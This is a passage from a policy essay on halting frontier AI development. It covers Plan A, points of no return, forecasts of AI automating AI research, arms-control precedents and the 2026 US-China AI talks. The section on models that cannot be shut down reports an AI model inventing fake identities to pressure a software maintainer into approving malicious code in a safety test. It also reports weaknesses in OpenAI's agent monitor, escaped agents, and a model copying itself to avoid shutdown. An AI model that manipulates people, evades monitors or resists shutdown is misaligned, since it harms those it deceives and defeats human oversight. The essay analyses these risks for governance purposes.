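Forethought's other suggestion is to freeze the supply of chips and let software improve slowly. In Gan's model, the response window shrinks only as compute grows, so a freeze would keep it from shrinking. But developers might have to rely on more efficient systems whose reasoning is harder for people to read, and a secret project could steal better algorithms more easily than chips. Forethought is unsure which approach is safer. It leans towards letting software improve first, because governments could add chips later more easily than they could persuade anyone to destroy them.

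It also raises a concern that supporters of the argument from China would share. Before the deal, the United States would have 80% of the world's compute and China 8%. By 2040 under Plan A, the United States would have 35% and China 20%, and China would have all the published algorithms. If the deal then collapsed and nobody destroyed any chips, China would be much better placed to win than it is now.

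### Who decides when to continue

Plan A's lack of a decision-making procedure becomes more serious once each country can destroy the other's chips. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* cites an example from the plan. In 2031 a Chinese company finds a promising way to let AI keep learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi, they threaten and shout at each other, and Xi eventually agrees to a ban in both countries.

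The critic objects that countries sign agreements partly to avoid settling disputes this way. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a dispute procedure so that the stronger country doesn't automatically win. Without such a procedure, a government would be putting its economy at its main rival's mercy and wouldn't know what might lead the rival to strike. The rival might strike for reasons unrelated to AI safety, such as a belief that its own economy could better survive without chips.

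As with sabotage under MAIM, it would be hard to know when to strike, because the only evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the conflicting judgments of a panel of experts about what they are seeing.

A co-author of the plan replied that the team had debated how much structure to include, and that open research and the threat of destruction would be a big improvement even if governments had to work out the rest as they went. Improvising may be enough for everyday disputes, but it is a weak answer for the decision to restart in 2040. Researchers will probably disagree about whether they have solved alignment, and both governments will be under pressure to say yes. A rule that development stays stopped unless both agree would at least prevent one government from restarting out of impatience, but it could also make the halt permanent.

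### Four points of no return

A halt comes too late if something irreversible has already happened, meaning a change that stopping afterwards can't undo. Four such changes matter most:

- **AI automates AI research.** Stopping human researchers and new training runs would no longer be enough, because existing models could continue the work. Governments would have to control how people used those models too.
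- **People can no longer shut a model down.** It might have copied itself to computers that nobody could find, or be able to defeat attempts to stop it.
- **Developers publish the weights of a dangerous model.** Nobody can recall every copy once people have downloaded them.
- **Compute becomes too widespread to count.** Inspectors could no longer tell whether anyone was breaking the rules.

Only the second would leave humans with no way to impose a halt. Governments could still switch off data centres after AI had automated research, for example, but they would have much less time to decide to do it.

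### How close AI is to automating AI research

AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code in June 2026, but researchers also choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company from August to October measuring how much AI had sped up the whole process. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes METR's estimate that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

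AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers told METR of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why doubling the pace of overall progress takes much more than doubling the work of researchers. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. AI has mainly sped up work on algorithms, so they must improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of that figure, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers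 use up the easy ones. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, gives a very uncertain estimate of about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, roughly a doubling of progress because of AI. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

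The AI Futures Project changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with this level of AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. The forecasters also see a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their simpler methods give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

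If they are right, Plan A would come too late, because its deal with China doesn't begin until 2029. The same group now wants the industry to pause first and governments to negotiate afterwards. The better verification methods would probably not be ready either, so governments that wanted to stop before this point would have to switch off the largest training sites.

### Reasons to expect a longer wait

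The November forecasts rely heavily on METR's estimate, which covers only one company. The speed-up falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress. METR also says that its tests are increasingly saturated, that their link to less clearly defined work is uncertain, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

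The AI Futures Project has also changed its forecasts before. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, had AI automating its own research in 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than before. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* found that progress on measurable predictions had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later revised to 75%. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that METR's findings implied three months later. Revising a forecast in response to new evidence is sensible, but revisions this large suggest that the next one could go in either direction.

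The amount of code is weaker evidence than it looks. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that Anthropic's eightfold increase in code meant AI had at least doubled what the company's researchers could accomplish. This calculation assumes each line is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. A commenter on Kwa's post said that AI lets a team test more product ideas, but that good ones turn up about as often as before. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites a study, reported by Ars Technica in October, in which coding agents produced more code but no more finished software, because people still had to review the code.

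Limited compute could also slow AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes a gradual takeoff in which AI has to help build more chip factories before it can become much smarter, a cycle that takes decades. The counterargument is that smarter researchers use chips more efficiently. About half of AI's growth since 2020 came from better algorithms, so making algorithmic progress ten times as fast would speed up AI about fivefold even with no new chips. But that assumes researchers could find ideas ten times as fast without more chips to test them on.

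These are good reasons to doubt that 2027 is likely, but they don't justify planning as though it were impossible. METR measured an acceleration that had already happened, and even the low figure of 1.3 would mean Anthropic's models were improving faster than before.

### Models that nobody can shut down

People can still shut down today's models, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in. To survive that shutdown, a model would have had to copy itself elsewhere, find enough chips to run on and stay hidden while people searched for it.

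Some of the behaviour needed for an escape has appeared in tests. Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Bot Mutiny reports. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also found weaknesses in the system OpenAI used up to July to monitor its own agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems. Nobody has measured how far models are from being able to escape for good, and Amodei's warning that they could threaten much of the internet within six to twelve months is one executive's judgement.

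Shutting AI down could also become politically impossible while it was still technically easy. Forethought notes that Nvidia successfully lobbied Washington to lift export controls on its chips. If most businesses depended on AI, the pressure against switching it off would be far stronger.

### Published weights

Companies have already published the weights of models that trail the best closed ones by about four months, and no halt can withdraw those weights. These models don't seem able to automate AI research, so it is probably not too late for a halt. But if an American company built a superhuman AI researcher in the middle of 2027 and the lag stayed the same, anyone could download something similar by the end of the year.

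The developer of such a model might decide not to publish it, or its government might forbid publication. Plan A would ban further advanced open-weight models, although one of its authors thinks the plan would still work without the ban. Theft could have some of the same effects as publication. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training method and perhaps the weights.

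Even if a model's weights were published, a government would need chips to run millions of copies or train a successor. Published weights would therefore be much more dangerous if inspectors had also lost track of the world's chips.

### Compute too widespread to count

This point is probably the furthest away, because governments could still trace nearly all existing chips, according to an estimate that Astral Codex Ten reports. Better algorithms bring it closer.

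Rapid growth in compute also means that the later governments freeze the supply, the more compute inspectors could miss. Suppose inspectors lost track of a thousandth of the world's compute. After the hundredfold growth that Forethought describes, the missing part in 2033 would equal a tenth of all the compute that existed in 2030. By 2040 it would equal ten times as much. If governments had frozen the supply in 2030 instead, the same error would leave only a thousandth of that year's compute unaccounted for.

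## What past agreements and the US–China talks of 2026 show

Each government that joined a halt would give up a technology that it might think could decide who dominates the world. Rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, though some cheated. The results of those agreements are a guide to what the United States and China could achieve, and a way to judge how far their 2026 talks went.

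### US–Soviet missile limits

In 1972, at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, let each side defend only two sites against missile attack. Each country used its own satellites to check that the other was complying, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

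Satellites were good enough because missile silos and large radars are hard to hide and take years to build. The Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but American satellites found it in 1983, before it was working. The Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation in 1989. One radar couldn't protect the country from thousands of warheads, so the United States had plenty of time to respond.

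The freeze didn't end the arms race, because it limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides put more warheads on each missile, and by the end of the 1980s the Soviet Union had several times as many strategic warheads as in 1972. The two countries began making real cuts only after 1987, when Mikhail Gorbachev accepted American inspectors on Soviet soil. But the treaties didn't last. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in 2019 it left a treaty on medium-range missiles after accusing Russia of cheating. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' strategic weapons, expired in February 2026.

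Aschenbrenner argues that arms control worked in the 1980s because neither side could gain much by building a few more weapons. That fits the missile freeze, but the ABM Treaty is harder to explain this way. A nearly perfect missile defence would have come close to giving its owner a decisive strategic advantage, yet both superpowers agreed not to pursue such a defence. They gave up less than it seems, though, because the defences of 1972 were expensive and worked badly. Governments may likewise find it easier to give up superintelligence while they still doubt that anyone can build it.

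Large data centres are about as easy to see from space as missile silos. But unlike a silo, which has only one use, a data centre may be serving customers or training a dangerous model. Better algorithms would also weaken a limit on chips, much as putting more warheads on each missile weakened the limit on launchers.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

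President Nixon unilaterally ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. The Soviet Union later signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Americans couldn't prove otherwise. A senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

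The Soviet biological weapons program is the best historical evidence for premise 3 of the argument from China, that a rival would carry on if the United States stopped. The Soviet Union carried on even though biological weapons added little to its nuclear arsenal, and some of its officials assumed that the Americans were cheating too. The program also shows how well a police state can keep a secret, even among tens of thousands of employees. But the Soviet lead in biological weapons never gave Moscow any power over the United States.

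Like AI, biological research relies on equipment with both peaceful and military uses, much of it owned by private companies. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft system for inspecting biological facilities, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing biodefence work and commercial secrets. The main difference is that a biological weapons laboratory can fit in a few rooms, while frontier AI needs enormous data centres, at least until algorithms improve.

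### The Montreal Protocol

The most successful of these agreements, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, limited a commercial product. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by about the end of the century, and later amendments turned this into a phase-out. Every country has joined the treaty, and together they have eliminated about 99% of the production of the chemicals it controls.

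Members report how much they produce, import and export, and scientists measure what is in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A second study traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China, where foam manufacturers were apparently using it illegally. After foreign scientists published this evidence, the Chinese government cracked down on the companies, and emissions soon fell.

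The treaty held partly because its members gave other countries reasons to join. They restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, and later set up a fund to help them pay for substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation, but by 1986 it supported international limits, which would also bind its foreign competitors. AI companies made much the same argument in 2026 when they said they would slow down only if their competitors did too.

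China might want a halt to set a common limit and let it catch up to that limit before it has to stop, and the ten extra years are a precedent for this. But CFCs could not help a country conquer a rival, and manufacturers could replace them at modest cost. Existing AI might be an adequate substitute for more capable systems in many businesses, but not for a general who expected superintelligence to win wars. The treaty could also work despite slow detection. Scientists took about six years to notice and report the illegal emissions, and a secret AI project might succeed in far less time.

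### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for international control of atomic energy. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and would have the right to inspect any country. Countries that cheated would face punishment, which the great powers could not veto. Once the controls were working, the United States would destroy its bombs.

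The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and then discuss controls. The Americans would have disarmed before anyone could check whether the Soviets were secretly building a bomb, which they were. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviets to open their country and stop their own work while the United States still had bombs and everyone who knew how to make them. Negotiators never settled the question, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

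The Baruch Plan never came into force, so there was no agreement to cheat on. It is the closest of the four cases to superintelligence, because one of two rivals was ahead in a new technology that both thought might be decisive. It is also an awkward precedent for Aschenbrenner's proposal that the United States win first and then offer China a share of the benefits in return for limits. The Americans made a similar offer in 1946, when they had the world's only atomic bombs, and Stalin preferred to catch up. Aschenbrenner could reply that the United States then had only about nine bombs and that a lead in superintelligence would be much more intimidating. But the country behind would still have to trust the leader to keep its word.

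A halt agreed before anyone had superintelligence would avoid part of this problem, because the leader would have no finished weapon to keep. The two sides would still have to agree on who opens its data centres first and what happens to the American lead in the meantime.

### Why arms control is rare

Arms races cost both sides money they would rather spend on something else, so in principle rivals should often be able to agree to keep the same balance of power with fewer weapons. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that such agreements are uncommon because a state has to be open enough to prove it is complying, and that openness can endanger it.

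An agreement therefore needs enough monitoring to catch cheating without endangering the state being monitored. If inspectors need to see more than a state can safely reveal, the two sides can't reach a deal, even if both want one and neither means to cheat. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

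Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons by the mid-1990s, but it never opened up enough to convince the inspectors. It had reason to fear inspections. American intelligence used them to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and in December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed some of those services.

A weaker state has a particular reason to refuse inspections, because they would reveal how weak it is. In 1955 Khrushchev rejected President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal, under which each country would have let the other photograph it from the air. The flights would have shown the Americans how few missiles and bombers the Soviet Union had. SALT became possible once the United States could count Soviet launchers by satellite, whether or not Moscow agreed, because a treaty would then reveal little more. Each side also had submarines hidden at sea, which the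 other couldn't destroy even if it knew how many there were.

This theory is a more serious objection to a halt than the claim that China can't be trusted, because it applies even if both governments are honest. Inspectors at a data centre might steal algorithms or help to plan sabotage. China might also want to hide how short of chips it is. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that arms control is hardest when a technology's military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones and when it is deeply embedded in both the economy and the armed forces. Both conditions apply to AI.

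But Coe and Vaynman don't conclude that agreement is impossible. Better monitoring could let inspectors confirm compliance while learning little else, and much of the verification technology now in development is meant to do that.

### The meetings in Beijing and Washington

The United States and China had little experience of negotiating about AI when 2026 began. Their officials had met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the discussion drifted from AI risks to politics and trade because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

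Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House didn't formally announce the dialogue at the time, but Trump and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent more or less confirmed it, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Fudan University (2026) judged that the visit had put AI into a more pragmatic framework and that the long-term prospects for cooperation were promising.

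The US and China planned to hold their first official AI-only talks of Trump's second term in mid-September, with Bessent leading the American side, according to two people briefed on the plans (Chen 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). Instead, the two countries' teams discussed AI during consultations on economic and trade issues. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the discussions candid, in-depth and constructive, but reported no result.

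Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On the morning of 24 September, Trump said he expected no move towards AI guardrails at the summit, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xinhua's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), the Chinese account of that day's talks, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should each play to their strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other. This was probably a criticism of American chip controls, though Xi didn't mention chips. Trump replied that AI mattered to humanity's future and that the two countries should keep talking about it.

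Both governments published lists of results after the visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which differ in small ways:

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed to establish it |
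| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's foreign ministry said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's new term, CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026) reports. Beijing kept using its own term. The difference hardly matters in practice, because Washington uses "super intelligence" for all AI.

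The incident channel could prevent a crisis. If escaped AI agents like OpenAI's in July broke into a Chinese company, a quick warning could keep Beijing from mistaking the break-in for an American cyberattack. But Berkowitz notes that the announcement didn't make clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would tell the other. The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

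Two days after the lists came out, the Chinese foreign ministry said that Beijing was willing to keep talking to Washington and that the United Nations should be central to governing AI (Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026)). Trump had rejected any global mechanism that same month, so the two governments agreed on holding bilateral talks but not on their goal.

### Shenzhen, and what happened to the November dialogue

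On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*.

Bessent was more specific on 10 November. In a speech in New York, he said that Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Sharing test methods would be a modest but real step, since two governments can't agree on a limit to AI capability unless they measure capability in similar ways.

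The presidents met on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Afterwards Trump told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). According to the official Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), Xi called for more communication to prevent AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. The account mentions neither the AI dialogue nor the incident channel. In it, Trump speaks of "super intelligence" and Xi of "artificial intelligence".

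Bessent reported the clearest result the next day, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version, in which AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The narrower version might cover only the decision to start an attack, whereas the first would also cover a drone choosing a target. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work, and the Chinese account of the meeting doesn't mention military decisions.

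A firmer precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included it in their published accounts, whereas the Shenzhen understanding, which covers more weapons, is known only from one minister's description. The Shenzhen understanding is also easy to keep, because few commanders want a machine to start a war without their approval. An officer who approved an AI's recommendation after two seconds' thought would arguably comply. It also doesn't limit how capable AI may become, so a company could build superintelligence without breaking it.

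Neither government appears to have announced by 5 December that the promised November dialogue had taken place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as due. The presidents discussed AI two days later, and the American side may count that as the exchange, since Bessent had said that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But a few minutes of discussion between presidents is a poor substitute for a meeting of officials with an agenda. Officials may also have met without publicity.

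There is also no public sign that the incident channel works. EconoTimes found that public statements didn't specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In the summer of 1963, the hotline between Washington and Moscow started working ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement to build it. By 5 December 2026, ten weeks had passed since the announcement in Washington. The comparison is a little harsh, because the 1963 agreement already specified the cables and teleprinters, while the 2026 announcement left much undecided.

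### What the talks left out

The published results of the three meetings contain no limit on developing more capable AI, no pause, and no threshold or trigger for either. They also don't describe how either country would verify such a limit. Neither country's account suggests that the presidents discussed the international effort that the "Pacing the Frontier" signatories had asked for.

Chip controls were missing from the AI commitments too, although Xi had wanted them loosened. Washington instead announced its new limits on rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. He saw no conflict between this and the understanding on military decisions, and he was right, because the understanding does not limit the race. An agreement that did limit development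 would be hard to separate from chip controls, because chips determine how fast each side could break out of it.

### Whether talking builds trust or replaces action

*Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for starting small, with a habit of talking. Officials who have never spoken to their counterparts are unlikely to manage a crisis well. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from July, expected the process to take at least one to two years and to produce several modest arrangements rather than an arms control treaty. It suggested starting with dangers that both governments already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and perhaps moving on to recursive self-improvement.

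Cold War history offers some support. The hotline opened the same summer that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators finished that treaty in less than two weeks, but scientists and diplomats had been arguing about how to detect tests since 1958. The treaty left out underground tests because the Soviets would allow at most three inspections a year and the Americans wanted seven. Years of apparently fruitless talks had taught both sides what they could check without inspectors, so once their leaders wanted an agreement, they could reach one quickly.

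An established communication channel can also fail when someone needs it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart. Beijing had cut several military contacts in August 2022 because the Speaker of the House had visited Taiwan. If China treats an AI channel the same way, that channel will be least reliable in a crisis.

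The opposite worry is that meetings let both presidents look responsible while their companies carry on as before. Talks can replace action if politicians cite them as a reason not to do more, and nothing agreed in 2026 would have set either side back in the race. But the talks probably didn't displace anything better, because neither government was about to accept a limit. They would do more harm if Congress or the companies delayed their own measures while waiting for a breakthrough.

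Time is the bigger problem with the gradual approach. SALT took two and a half years to negotiate, but American and Soviet missiles changed slowly enough for the agreement to remain relevant. If building trust takes one to two years from July 2026, officials will finish between July 2027 and July 2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027. If that forecast is right, officials might finish building trust after they most needed it. If AI takes longer, even slow talks could prepare for an agreement, provided they move on to testing and verification.

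Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could get the incident channel working there by naming the offices that run it and the events that each side must report. Neither step requires new technology, inspections or any concession on chips, so a failure to take them would be a bad sign for harder agreements.
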